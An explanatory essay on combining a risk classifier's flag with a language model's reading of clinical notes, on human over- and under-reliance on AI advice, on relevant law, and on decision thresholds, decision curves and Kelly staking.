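A language model can also start from a statistical forecast and change it only where it has a reason. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents*, built such a system at the travel company Trip.com. A statistical model called TimesFM forecasts daily ticket sales, and the program locks that forecast so that nobody can overwrite it. The language model edits a copy, where it can multiply, add to or cap the values over a range of dates, or replace those on particular days. The program checks every edit and logs it with the evidence behind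 it.

The test covered one Chinese air route over 23 days in February 2026, including the Spring Festival holiday. During the holiday, TimesFM's forecasts missed by an average of 263% of actual sales, because it carried on the level from before the holiday. Prophet, a statistical method that had the holiday dates, missed by 156%, and the forecast edited by the language model missed by 33%. The language model made two edits, one for the days before the festival and one for the festival itself, both based on the same days of the lunar calendar in earlier years.

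The holiday was a broken-leg case, an obvious fact that TimesFM's forecast had left out. The test shows that a language model can repair such a forecast, but it covered only one holiday on one route and included no simple baseline, such as copying the previous year's festival week. It is weak evidence about a classifier that is right 65% of the time, whose errors rarely have such an obvious cause.

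### A procedure for the hospital

These results support a procedure in which the language model reads the notes and a short program combines its reading with the flag.

The hospital should get the language model's estimate from the notes before showing it the flag. Once the language model has seen both, nobody can tell how much its estimate still reflects its own reading of the notes, and in Kawada and Kellis's tests much of that reading was lost. The strongest models may not have this weakness, but asking first takes only one extra request. The prompt should state the 20% base rate, and asking for several weighted estimates may help to avoid answers of 0% and 100%.

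Next, the hospital should record what each input was based on. For the classifier, it should record the list of variables and the time of the readings. For the language model, it should record the exact text the model received, including any mention of vital signs or an earlier alert. The hospital can then see where it needs to discount for overlap and avoid a blanket rule such as "count each source once", which made the best models perform worse in Shao and colleagues' test.

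The program then adds the language model's log-odds to the flag's discounted 0.31 and returns 48%. In Shao and colleagues' test, a program gave the exact answer every time; the best language models matched it and the others did worse. Jhang describes a similar system called LEAP, in which a language model judges how strongly each piece of evidence points to an outcome and a fixed calculation turns those judgements into a probability.

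Strictly separating the two steps may keep the model from noticing something in the notes that the flag would have prompted it to see. The hospital can allow a second look when the flag and the notes disagree widely. As in Alur and colleagues' best version, the model should look for particular facts, such as a laboratory result that arrived late, and not just reconsider its number. A new fact can be used to correct an input before the program runs again. If the model finds nothing, the 48% stays unchanged.

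Finally, the hospital should log the first estimate, the flag, the discount, the result, any later correction and the reason for it, and what happened to the patient. The original numbers should stay unchanged, like Liao and colleagues' locked forecast. The log should also include the model's version, because a supplier can update a model without notice, and the exact prompt, because Shao and colleagues found that even the sentence asking for the answer can change how a model combines evidence.

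A hospital that still prefers to put the flag in the prompt can check how its language model behaves. It can take 200 past patients, get an estimate for each without the flag and then with it, and plot the second estimate against the first on the log-odds scale. For the flagged patients, the points should lie along a line with a slope of 1, raised by between 0 and 0.62. A slope of 0.4 would mean that the model is giving too little weight to its first estimate. The hospital should average several runs of the first estimate, because random variation in it makes the slope look flatter than it is.

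Comparing accuracy, unlike this check, requires outcomes. If the language model's combined estimate is typically 55% where the correct one is 48%, the expected difference in Brier score is only 0.005 per patient, and an 80% chance of detecting it would require about 1,600 patients. If the combined estimate is 44% where the correct one is 17%, about 65 patients would be enough.

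## Relying too much or too little on one input

A program can combine the flag and the narrative judgement and return 48%, but the doctor who reads that number may ignore it or decide on the flag alone. Over-reliance means following an input more than its evidence justifies, and under-reliance means following it less than its evidence justifies.

In the hospital example, the flag justifies a shift of 0.31 in log-odds, from 40% to 48%. A doctor who hears that the classifier is 65% accurate and moves to 65% has shifted by 1.02, more than three times the justified shift. If she stays at 40%, she has given the flag no weight. Her reliance on the flag can be measured by dividing her actual shift by the justified shift, and the right value is 1.

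*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) defines trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability to someone else, and reliance as acting on their advice. A doctor who doubts a classifier may follow it anyway because her hospital requires a written justification whenever she overrides it. Raees and Papangelis conclude that measuring people's trust in an AI doesn't show whether they rely on it appropriately. Being influenced by an input isn't the same as relying on it too much, since a useful input should change the estimate.

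### Agreeing with a 65% classifier 90% of the time

Suppose half of the patients deteriorate, the classifier is right for 65% of all patients, and the doctor's final answer matches its prediction in 90% of cases. Whether she relies on it too much depends on what else she knows.

| What the doctor knows besides the verdict | Best rate of agreement | Accuracy at the best rate | Accuracy at 90% agreement |
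|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 65% | 62% |
| A blood test that exposes 10 wrong verdicts per 100 patients | 90% | 75% | 75% |
| Her own reading, right 80% of the time with unrelated errors | 59% | 80% | 69% |

A doctor who knows nothing else should always follow the classifier, so agreeing 90% of the time is under-reliance. With the blood test, 90% is exactly right. With a good reading of her own, it is over-reliance. Her reading differs from the verdict for 41 patients in 100, and she is right about 28 of them, but to reach 90% agreement she has to give way on 31. (The last column assumes that she chooses at random which patients to give way on, or to depart from the verdict on.)

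In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) measure reliance only in cases where the person's own answer differs from the AI's. They compare how often the person follows the AI in those cases with how often an ideal decision-maker with the same information would. Over-reliance means following the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would.

Many researchers use a simpler definition, in which over-reliance is accepting wrong advice and under-reliance is rejecting right advice. This judges a decision by its outcome. A doctor with no other information does best by always following the 65% classifier, yet by this definition she over-relies in 35% of cases. The definition can also contradict other evidence about reliance. When a person and an AI together do worse than the AI alone, the person seems to have relied on it too little, but in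 several experiments most of the loss came from people accepting the AI's wrong answers, which this definition counts as over-reliance.

Guo and colleagues resolve this by separating how often people follow the AI from how well they choose the cases. Suppose a doctor and the classifier disagree about 100 patients. Information in the patients' files shows that the classifier is 80% likely to be right about 30 of them and 20% likely to be right about the other 70. An ideal decision-maker follows the classifier for the 30 and gets 80 right on average. A doctor who can tell the two groups apart but follows the classifier 50 times gets 68 right. The 12 correct answers she loses are a reliance loss, and telling her how accurate the classifier is may help. A colleague who follows the classifier 30 times but picks the cases at random gets about 55 right, fewer than the 62 he would get by always keeping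 his own answer. The 25 correct answers he loses are a discrimination loss, and telling him to follow the classifier more or less often would not recover them all.

### Why people misjudge an input

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and miss errors that one had the information to catch. It is rarely a deliberate choice to hand over responsibility. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* describes lawyers who filed a court brief citing six cases that a language model had made up, which they could have checked. In the hospital, a busy doctor might see no flag and not open the notes, although 12% of unflagged patients deteriorate and the notes might mention new confusion.

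People can also monitor an algorithm poorly. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which people who could correct an algorithm were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations.

Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to a number seen before forming a view. A doctor who reads "65%" before opening the notes will tend to lower that estimate too little when the notes support a lower one. She can avoid this by writing down her own estimate before she sees the model's, which also gives the hospital the record it needs to measure how much she relies on the model.

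People also treat agreement between sources as stronger evidence than it is, as the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study did with the AI's predictions. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* cites evidence that people examine an AI's reasoning less closely when they agree with its conclusion.

The language model's 40% comes with a readable explanation, while the flag is one word on a screen. Users often mistake polished writing for accuracy, according to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI*, and models tend to agree with what users already believe. *Show me the evidence* (2026) reports that fluent summaries led people to wrong conclusions in earlier fact-checking studies. Its own experiment instead used explanations that picked out parts of the evidence and described how they supported the AI's verdict. People who saw these did not rely on wrong advice more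 than people who saw no explanation. The hospital could ask its language model to quote the lines in the notes behind its estimate, though a model that quotes selectively could still mislead.

Algorithm aversion leads people to rely too little on a model. They discount an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when it still does better than the human alternative. A classifier that is right 65% of the time will trigger this quickly, because it has an 88% chance of making at least one error in its first five patients. Yet if it was right about 650 of 1,000 test patients, one more mistake lowers its measured accuracy only from 65% to 64.9%. Other experiments have found the opposite, algorithm appreciation, where lay people give more weight to advice from an algorithm than to the same advice from a person. A hospital therefore can't assume which way its staff will err.

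### How people and AI do together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The paper reports the differences as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two average performances divided by the spread of individual results.

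People working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 (95% range 0.07 to 0.39). In decisions between fixed options, which are closest to the hospital's, the shortfall was 0.27. Some of the shortfall may come from picking the better performer after seeing the results, which favours whichever side was lucky.

When the person was better than the AI, the two together beat either alone by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the two together did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. They illustrate this with one research team's tests on two tasks, in which the AI was right 73% of the time on each.

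| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together | Perfect choice between the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | 88% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | 95% |

The last column shows the accuracy of someone who always chose whichever input was right, if the inputs' errors were unrelated. People came close to it with the birds but not with the reviews. This is mildly encouraging for a 65% classifier, because a good doctor may well be more accurate than it, but a hospital must check that she is. The untrained people who judged defendants were slightly less accurate than COMPAS.

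The team has since repeated the review with AI agents that search for studies, read them and extract the results. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, report 1,955 results from 420 papers, all on generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. Only 171 of the results included the AI working alone, so the 0.35 rests on far fewer results than the 0.53. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, and the agents may have made mistakes in the others. The update also leaves out experiments with simple predictive models, so the 2024 review is still the better guide to a classifier's flag, while the update is the better guide to the language model's 40%.

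Pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, although other features of those experiments may explain the gain. In the hospital, this could mean that the doctor examines the patient and records what she finds, and a formula weighs her findings.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that the 2024 review's result is too pessimistic because most participants had no chance to learn. Only 10 of its 74 papers included conditions in which people found out the right answer. With that feedback, human–AI pairs did better than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.12, and without it they did worse by 0.17. Neither figure is clearly different from zero, and the gap between them is uncertain. AI explanations were associated with losses of 0.31 when people got no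 feedback and gains of 0.30 when they did, but the gain comes from only 24 results, and no experiment varied feedback while keeping everything else the same.

The typical experiment lasted 30 cases. Even with perfect feedback on 30 cases, participants could estimate a 65% classifier's accuracy only to within 17 points, so they could not have learned much about how far to trust it. Doctors have a much better chance of learning this if their hospital reports outcomes to them for a year.

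There is no quick, reliable way to correct over-reliance or under-reliance. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance, many of which tried to improve it with explanations or changes to the interface. Seven found that this helped, five found that it did harm, and six found no clear effect. The participants were novices in 20 of the 22 studies.

### A deliberately poor assistant

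Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, tested how people use poor advice. In November 2023, 991 people forecast six quantities, such as the number of refugees and migrants who would reach Europe by sea in December. Some could chat with GPT-4 Turbo instructed to follow the methods of superforecasters. Others had the same model instructed to be overconfident and ignore base rates. A control group had an older, weaker model that gave no forecasts.

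The good assistant cut the average error by 24% compared with the control group, and the poor one by 28%, a difference that chance could easily explain. Without one question, on the computing power of the Bitcoin network, the reductions were 41% and 29%, but the researchers decided to leave it out only after seeing the data.

People apparently didn't just copy the poor assistant. When the researchers asked it directly for the refugee figure, its answer was 471% too high, yet its users' average error on that question was slightly smaller than the control group's. But the researchers had removed the most extreme errors, which may have hidden some people who did copy it. They also didn't record anyone's forecast before the chat, so nobody can calculate how far the advice moved people. The gain over the control group may come as much from using a stronger model, or from having something to argue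 with, as from the forecasts.

### Which of two scores the reviewers saw

Lee, Alvero and colleagues ran their experiment at a selective American university in the 2021–22 admissions cycle. Reviewers saw a score from 1 to 10 beside each application, based on how likely the university had been to admit similar applicants in the past. The researchers built two models with the same method and the same kinds of information, training one on a single year of applications and the other on two years. The models were about equally accurate but gave different scores to 73% of the 19,545 applicants. For each applicant, the researchers chose at random which model's score the reviewers saw.

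Among the 14,305 applicants with two different scores, showing the higher one raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, with a 95% range from about −0.2 to 1.1. Larger gaps between the scores had no consistent effect either. Admission rates still rose steadily with the displayed score, because reviewers were mostly responding to the same strengths that the models had picked up. Someone who looked only at how often reviewers agreed with the scores would have wrongly concluded that the scores had a strong influence.

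The result is less precise than it looks, because the experiment can't rule out an increase of 1.1 percentage points. Only about 4% of these applicants got in, so that increase would improve an applicant's chances by about a quarter. The researchers also can't tell whether reviewers gave the score little weight or took it seriously but treated small differences as noise. They can't tell whether reviewers relied on it too little either, because the score predicts the university's own decisions and there was no later outcome to check it against.

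These reviewers were experienced, had essays and recommendation letters to read, and worked without an automatic cut-off. Staff on a ward where a flag automatically triggers an overnight stay could respond very differently. Lee, Alvero and colleagues cite a study of a child-welfare hotline where workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score misestimated the risk, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

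### When everyone uses the same input

Reliance that is harmless in one hospital can be dangerous across a health system. The balanced classifier misses 35% of patients who deteriorate. A patient who will deteriorate may go to a second hospital after the first sends them home. The chance that both hospitals' classifiers miss the patient is about 12% if their errors are unrelated, but 35% if both hospitals use the same classifier and the patient's readings haven't changed.

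When many institutions rely on the same model, its failure affects them all at once. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that some change, such as a new type of monitor, makes a classifier useless. If 20 hospitals have separate classifiers that fail independently, about one of them will fail each year. If all 20 use the same classifier, it will fail about once every 20 years, and every hospital will be affected. The average number of hospitals affected per year is the same, but when the shared classifier fails, no neighbouring hospital has a working one to reveal the problem. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* warns of the same danger in finance, where several trading systems that misread the same news could cause a sudden crash.

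A shared classifier also has advantages, since its supplier can test it on many more patients and a single correction reaches every hospital. The danger is greatest when it replaces a hospital's other inputs, because comparing it with a separate judgement is one of the few ways to notice that it has stopped working. Language models raise the same problem, since hospitals with the same supplier will have the same model and may get the same faulty update. Schoenegger and colleagues found no consistent evidence that a shared assistant worsened a group's combined forecast by making people's forecasts more alike.

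### Three checks and what they cost

The first check is to remove each input and see whether the decision changes. The program gives 48% for the patient with both inputs, 40% without the flag, and 32% without the narrative judgement. In the last case the flag gets its full weight because it has no other input to overlap with. If the hospital keeps patients above 45%, removing either input changes the decision, so staff should check both. If it keeps patients above 30%, removing either one leaves the decision the same.

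Permanently dropping the flag reduces accuracy, while running this calculation does not. For patients whom the language model rates near 40%, dropping the flag would raise the average Brier score by about 0.005 if half of the flag's evidence is already in the notes, and by 0.021 if the errors are unrelated.

Testing doctors is harder than testing a program, because a doctor who has seen the flag can't then judge the case as if they hadn't. The hospital could hide the flag for a random half of patients, but those patients would lose any benefit from it. The design that Lee, Alvero and colleagues used avoids this by showing a score for every case and varying only which of two equally good models it comes from. But a hospital that keeps about half of its patients overnight would need about 1,500 patients on whom the two models disagree to measure the effect on overnight stays to within five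 percentage points.

Another check is to cap how far any one input can shift the estimate. Suppose no input may change the odds by more than a factor of four. Starting from 20%, the language model could then raise the estimate to at most 50% or lower it to about 6%. The cap would not affect the flag, which multiplies the odds by only 1.86, or a move from 20% to 40%, which multiplies them by about 2.7.

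The cap can worsen estimates for patients with unusually strong evidence. If the language model correctly gives a patient 90%, lowering the estimate to 50% adds 0.16 to the expected Brier score. If it has misread the notes and the true chance is 20%, the cap reduces the expected score by 0.40. So the cap is worthwhile only if more than two in seven such estimates are mistakes of that size. It is most useful before the hospital has enough records to check the model's calibration. Until then, a doctor can still override the capped estimate based on a fact that someone else has checked, such as the sedative overdose.

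The hospital should also audit cases in which the flag and the narrative judgement point in opposite directions, recording which one the doctor followed and which was right. If the classifier is right in 40 of 100 such cases and doctors can't tell which 40, always following the narrative judgement gets 60 right. Siding with the classifier in a random 40% of cases gets only 52 right on average.

An audit of disagreements takes staff time but doesn't reduce accuracy. However, it can't find cases that both inputs get wrong. COMPAS and the pooled participants were both wrong about 185 defendants, more than half of the errors each made, and such an audit would have missed all of them. So the hospital should also review a random sample of cases in which the inputs agreed.

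### Legal limits on letting a score decide

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It allows exceptions, such as explicit consent, and sets tighter limits for health data. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) applied it to SCHUFA, a German agency that computes credit scores for banks. Although the bank made the loan decision, the Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, the Court relied on a finding that a low score led banks to refuse the loan in almost all cases. *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, by the law firm Bristows, adds that the Court read Article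 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it.

The ruling depends on how much people rely on the score in practice, so a doctor's signature may not protect a hospital if she nearly always follows the flag. The removal test could provide useful evidence because it shows whether the flag changes her decisions.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled that judges may consider COMPAS risk scores at sentencing but may not use them to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. It also required a written warning about the tool's limits, including that its scores describe groups of offenders, not individuals. Judges still have to decide how much weight to give the score.

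The EU's AI Act goes further by requiring "high-risk" systems to be designed so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or stop them. An amending law delayed these duties in July 2026. For stand-alone systems, such as those used in credit assessment and hiring, they now begin on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For AI in products such as medical devices, which would probably include the hospital's classifier, the National Law Review gives the date as 2 August 2028. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that the delay did not change the oversight duties themselves for stand-alone systems.

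## From a combined probability to a decision

Whether a 48% chance of deterioration is high enough to keep the patient depends on how bad each possible mistake would be. Suppose that keeping a patient who would have been fine at home has a cost of *C*, and sending home a patient who then deteriorates has a cost of *M*. If *p* is the chance of deterioration, keeping the patient costs (1−*p*)*C* on average and sending them home costs *pM*. Keeping is cheaper when *pM* is greater than (1−*p*)*C*, which rearranges to:

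*p* > *C* / (*C* + *M*)

The right-hand side is the decision threshold, the probability above which acting does less harm on average than not acting. *Decision curve analysis revisited* derives the same formula from the benefit of treating an ill person and the harm of treating a healthy one. Only the ratio between the harm of a missed case and the harm of acting unnecessarily matters, so nobody has to put an absolute value on either. The threshold is 50% if the two mistakes are equally bad, and 10% if a miss is nine times as bad as an unnecessary night in hospital.

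*A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives a question that doctors can use to find their own ratio. For prostate cancer, the question is how many biopsies they would do, at most, to find one dangerous cancer. A doctor who answers ten has a threshold of 10%. The hospital could ask its doctors how many patients they would keep overnight, at most, to catch one who deteriorates. The answer can vary with the patient, since a man with young children may want a biopsy at a lower risk than an older man who dislikes invasive procedures.

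### When the flag can change the decision

If the classifier's errors are unrelated to the language model's, the flag raises this patient's estimate from 40% to 55%, and the absence of a flag would have lowered it to 26%. The classifier can therefore change the decision only if the threshold for keeping the patient overnight is between 26% and 55%, which corresponds to a miss being about 0.8 to 2.8 times as bad as a needless night. If half of the flag's evidence is already in the notes, the range shrinks to thresholds between 33% and 48%.

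The balanced classifier can move a narrative judgement across a threshold only if the judgement's odds are within a factor of 1.86 of the threshold's odds.

| How much worse a miss is | Threshold | Narrative judgements for which the classifier can matter |
|---|---|---|
| Equally bad | 50% | 35% to 65% |
| 2 times | 33% | 21% to 48% |
| 4 times | 20% | 12% to 32% |
| 9 times | 10% | 6% to 17% |
| 19 times | 5% | 3% to 9% |

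If a miss is nine times worse than a false alarm, the patient at 40% stays whatever the balanced classifier shows. If the hospital used the sensitive classifier instead, the absence of a flag would lower the estimate to 10.2%, still just above the 10% threshold for discharge.

### What the flag is worth

The value of information is how much it lowers the expected loss, so information that can't change a decision has no value for that decision. If the two mistakes are equally bad and each has a loss of 1, a doctor who doesn't have the classifier sends home every patient with a 40% risk of deteriorating. Of 100 such patients, 40 deteriorate, so the expected loss is 0.40 per patient.

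With the classifier, she keeps the patients it flags. It flags 26 of the 40 who deteriorate and 21 of the 60 who don't. She admits 21 patients needlessly and misses 14 who deteriorate, so the expected loss falls to 0.35. The classifier prevents five mistakes per 100 patients, and the hospital should use it if collecting the data costs less than those mistakes.

The flag prevents the most mistakes for patients at the 50% threshold, where it prevents 15 per 100. It prevents none for patients below 35%.

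If half of the flag's evidence is already in the notes, the flag raises the patient's probability only from 40% to 48%. The flag has no value here because the doctor sends the patient home with or without it. Including it would still improve the average Brier score, so a better forecast doesn't always lead to better decisions.

### Decision curves

A hospital whose doctors disagree about the threshold can compare its options at many thresholds at once. Vickers and Elkin introduced a way to do this in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). For each threshold *t*, they calculate a model's net benefit:

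net benefit = true positives/*n* − (false positives/*n*) × *t*/(1−*t*)

Here *n* is the number of patients, a true positive is a deteriorating patient the hospital keeps, and a false positive is a stable patient it keeps. The last factor is the threshold expressed as odds, so at a threshold of 10%, nine unnecessary nights offset the benefit of keeping one deteriorating patient. A decision curve plots the net benefit against the threshold.

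For each of the three classifiers that are 65% accurate, the table gives the net benefit per 1,000 patients at the 20% base rate if the hospital keeps exactly the patients that classifier flags. Keeping nobody always has a net benefit of zero.

| Threshold | Keep everyone | Balanced | Sensitive | Uninformative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 111 | 99 | 143 | 28 |
| 20% | 0 | 60 | 98 | 0 |
| 30% | −143 | 10 | 39 | −36 |
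| 40% | −333 | −57 | −40 | −83 |

At a threshold of 10%, a hospital that followed the balanced classifier would do worse than one that kept every patient, because 12% of the patients the classifier doesn't flag deteriorate. At 40%, it would do worse than one that kept none, because only 32% of flagged patients deteriorate. On its own, the balanced classifier is useful for thresholds between 12% and 32%, and the sensitive one for thresholds between 4% and 35%.

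Vickers and colleagues suggest a way to account for the trouble of using a model. The hospital decides how many patients it would be willing to run through a perfect model to find one true case, then subtracts one divided by that number from the net benefit. If the number is 100, it subtracts 10 per 1,000, which cancels all of the balanced classifier's net benefit at a threshold of 30%.

Poor calibration also lowers net benefit, but the AUC does not measure calibration. For example, a man might refuse a biopsy if a model put his 40% risk of cancer at 4%.

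Doctors should decide which thresholds are reasonable before they look at the curve. Vickers and colleagues warn against using the curve to choose the best threshold, because the threshold depends on the harms of the two mistakes, not on the model's performance. Clinical researchers now often report results for a range of thresholds. *A Parsimonious Machine Learning Model for Predicting Invasive Coronary Angiography Referral*, a study of heart patients, gives the consequences per 1,000 patients at thresholds from 5% to 30%.

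The hospital already has the language model's estimates, so it should draw one curve for those alone and another for the formula that also uses the flag. The gap between the curves is what the flag contributes.

### Repeated stakes

Some decision-makers, such as investors and gamblers, also choose how much to risk. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, worked out the best stake for a gambler who can bet repeatedly on tips that are sometimes wrong.

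Suppose that the tips are right with probability *q*, the bets pay even odds, and the gambler stakes a fraction *f* of his capital each time. A win multiplies his capital by 1+*f* and a loss multiplies it by 1−*f*. The logarithm of his capital therefore grows on average by:

*q* ln(1+*f*) + (1−*q*) ln(1−*f*)

Setting the derivative with respect to *f* to zero gives *f* = 2*q* − 1. With tips that are right 65% of the time, he should stake 30% of his capital on each bet.

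Staking everything would give a higher average result, but only because of a few enormous wins. After ten bets, gamblers who staked everything would have an average of 13.8 times their starting capital, but 98.7% of them would have nothing.

The table shows the typical growth per bet if the true success rate is 65% or only 55%.

| Stake | True rate 65% | True rate 55% |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | +4.7% | −1.6% |
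| 15% | +3.5% | +0.4% |
| 10% | +2.5% | +0.5% |

A gambler who stakes 30% of his capital on each bet when the true rate is 55% will typically have about a fifth of it left after 100 bets. The 30% stake loses money in the long run at any true rate below 57.6%, and a measured accuracy of 65% on 100 test cases doesn't rule out a true rate that low. Halving the stake reduces growth by about a quarter if the 65% is right, and still makes money if the true rate is 55%.

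A model tends to be less accurate in use than its measured accuracy, which is a reason to stake less. Uncertainty about the true rate doesn't by itself change the best stake. If the rate is equally likely to be 55% or 75%, the next bet still has a 65% chance of winning, and the best stake is still 30%.

*The Axiomatic Trader* (2026) gives a formula for the correction. If true edges vary with a standard deviation of *s* and the estimate has a standard error of *τ*, the gambler should stake *s*²/(*s*²+*τ*²) of the Kelly amount. Suppose the true accuracies of comparable models vary around 50% with a standard deviation of 5 points. A test on 100 cases has a standard error of 4.8 points, so the fraction is 0.52 and the stake falls from 30% to about 16%. With 1,000 test cases, it would be about 27%. A gambler who has already lowered his estimate of the accuracy in this way would be making the same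 correction twice if he also cut the stake.

With a threshold of 50%, a flag raises the patient's estimate from 40% to above the threshold only if the classifier's true sensitivity and specificity are above 60%. At exactly 60%, the flag's likelihood ratio is 1.5 and the estimate becomes exactly 50%. A flag would therefore change the decision if the hospital expects the supplier's 65% to hold for its own patients, but not if it expects that figure to fall to 58%.

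The stake also depends on the odds. The general Kelly stake is [*rp* − (1−*p*)]/*r*, where *p* is the chance of winning and *r* is the profit on each unit staked. If a bookmaker's odds already imply a 65% chance, a forecaster who is right 65% of the time should stake nothing.

Knowing the formula doesn't guarantee that anyone will use it. In *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026), five language models each bet on a simulated 2023–24 English Premier League season five times. Average losses ranged from 8% of capital for GPT-5.4 to 90% for Kimi K2.5, and six of the 25 runs ended with nothing. The models lost mainly because they predicted matches less accurately than the bookmakers' odds did. The bookmakers' margin of about 5% made profits harder still, and poor staking made the losses worse. Nearly every model discussed Kelly's rule, but in seven runs the model wrote the code for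 it and never used it. In one run, Kimi had a correct function but ended by accidentally betting 98% of its remaining money on one match. Stronger models have appeared since, but a hospital would still be wise to have its program apply the threshold automatically.

### One decision with no long run

Kelly's rule suits a gambler who keeps reinvesting his winnings. Kelly pointed out that a gambler who is allowed to bet only one dollar a week, and can't reinvest his winnings, should put the whole dollar on the bet with the highest expected return. If the game stops after a fixed number of bets, the best stake depends on how much the gambler values a fortune compared with being broke.

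The patient makes this decision once, and it may be irreversible. The threshold formula still applies, because it compares the expected losses of two actions and doesn't assume repeated decisions. The severity of an irreversible outcome belongs in *M*. If a miss could be fatal, *M* is large and the threshold is low, but the probability estimate stays the same.

Some people would say that no number of needless nights can outweigh a death, but a rule that gave death infinite weight couldn't choose between keeping a patient and discharging them, because hospital stays also cause some deaths, for example through infections and falls. If they caused none, the threshold would be zero and the hospital would have to keep every patient indefinitely.

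A mistaken action usually does less harm if it can be undone. If the doctor can send the patient home at midnight when the readings look good, a needless admission might do half as much harm as a needless full night. If a missed case is four times as bad as a needless full night, this lowers the threshold for admission from 20% to 11%.

A one-off decision has no record of similar cases, so the probability may be a poor estimate. The doctor can then check whether any plausible value would change the decision. If the true probability could be anywhere from 25% to 70% and the threshold is 10%, she doesn't need a better estimate.

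### What acting would change

A forecast of deterioration doesn't show whether staying in hospital would help. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, make this objection to risk scores in general. They sort people by what would happen under each decision. In the hospital's case, a patient may be:

- *safe*, and stay well in either place
- *preventable*, and deteriorate only at home
- *hopeless*, and deteriorate in either place
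- *backlash*, and deteriorate only in hospital, like a frail patient who becomes confused on an unfamiliar ward and falls

A score that estimates patients' risk at home gives the same figure to a preventable case and a hopeless one, although only the patient with the preventable case would benefit from staying in the hospital.

The threshold formula can account for this if *M* includes only the harm that staying would prevent. Suppose a miss would be nine times as bad as a needless night if the ward could have prevented all the harm. The ward might prevent 60% of the harm for a patient with an infection it can treat early, which makes *M* 5.4 and the threshold 16%. It might prevent only 10% for a patient in the last days of an incurable illness, which makes *M* 0.9 and the threshold 53%. If both patients have a probability of 48%, the first should stay and the second should go home.

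*The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives a different formula for cases where treatment can harm anyone who receives it, including those who need it. The threshold is the risk of harm from treatment divided by the share of bad outcomes that treatment prevents. If a drug prevents 10% of heart attacks and causes an equally serious side effect in 1% of patients, the threshold is 10%. If it prevents 20%, the threshold is 5%. The threshold doubles for a patient who minds the side effect twice as much as a heart attack.

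Past records may not show how much harm a hospital stay prevents, because nobody can see how the same patient would have done with the other choice. Doctors also keep the patients who worry them most, so patients kept in hospital may do worse than those sent home even if staying helps. The hospital could get better evidence by randomly choosing whether to keep or send home patients close to the threshold, for whom the two options look about equally good.

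### When the errors fall on different people

The threshold formula adds up harms regardless of who suffers them. In the hospital, a miss harms the patient, but keeping the patient overnight may also harm someone waiting for the bed. Suppose a miss is nine times as bad as a needless night, so the threshold for the patient alone is 10%. If occupying the bed also does the next patient as much harm as two needless nights, the expected harm is 2 + (1−*p*) from keeping the patient and 9*p* from sending them home. The threshold rises to 30%, so a patient at 26% would stay if the hospital were half empty but go home if it were full.

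In bail decisions, detention harms the defendant and release may harm a stranger. Imai and colleagues studied this in a trial in Utah, where judges saw a risk score, the Public Safety Assessment, for a random half of defendants. Without the score, judges set cash bail in 53% of cases even though the score would have recommended release. With it, they did so in 46%. Whether the score improved decisions depended on how much harm the researchers assigned to cash bail and to new crimes. The more harm they assigned to cash bail, the more often the decisions made with the score were better.

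Imai and colleagues also allow an extra penalty, which they call regret, for detaining someone who would not have reoffended. A judge with only two options could get the same effect by giving more weight to the harm of needless detention. Some people reject the whole calculation because they think a court shouldn't detain one person to lower the average risk to others. Better predictions can't settle that disagreement, but writing down the weights lets the people affected see how much each person's harm counted.

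### Options besides yes and no

The doctor can also get more evidence before deciding. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer replaced the single threshold with two. The doctor should neither test nor treat if the probability of disease is below the lower threshold, treat without testing if it is above the upper one, and test first if it is in between.

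Suppose that a miss costs as much as four needless nights, and that a blood test, including the wait, costs a tenth of a night. The test detects 90% of the patients who will deteriorate and gives a false alarm for 20% of the others, with errors unrelated to the other inputs. The expected costs, in nights, are:

- sending the patient home: 4*p*
- testing, then following the result: 0.1 + 0.4*p* + 0.2(1−*p*)
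- keeping the patient: 1−*p*

Testing has the lowest expected loss when the estimate is between 8% and 58%. For the patient at 48%, the expected loss is 0.40 nights with a test and 0.52 nights if they are kept without one. A negative result would lower the estimate to about 10%, below the 20% threshold, so the patient could go home.

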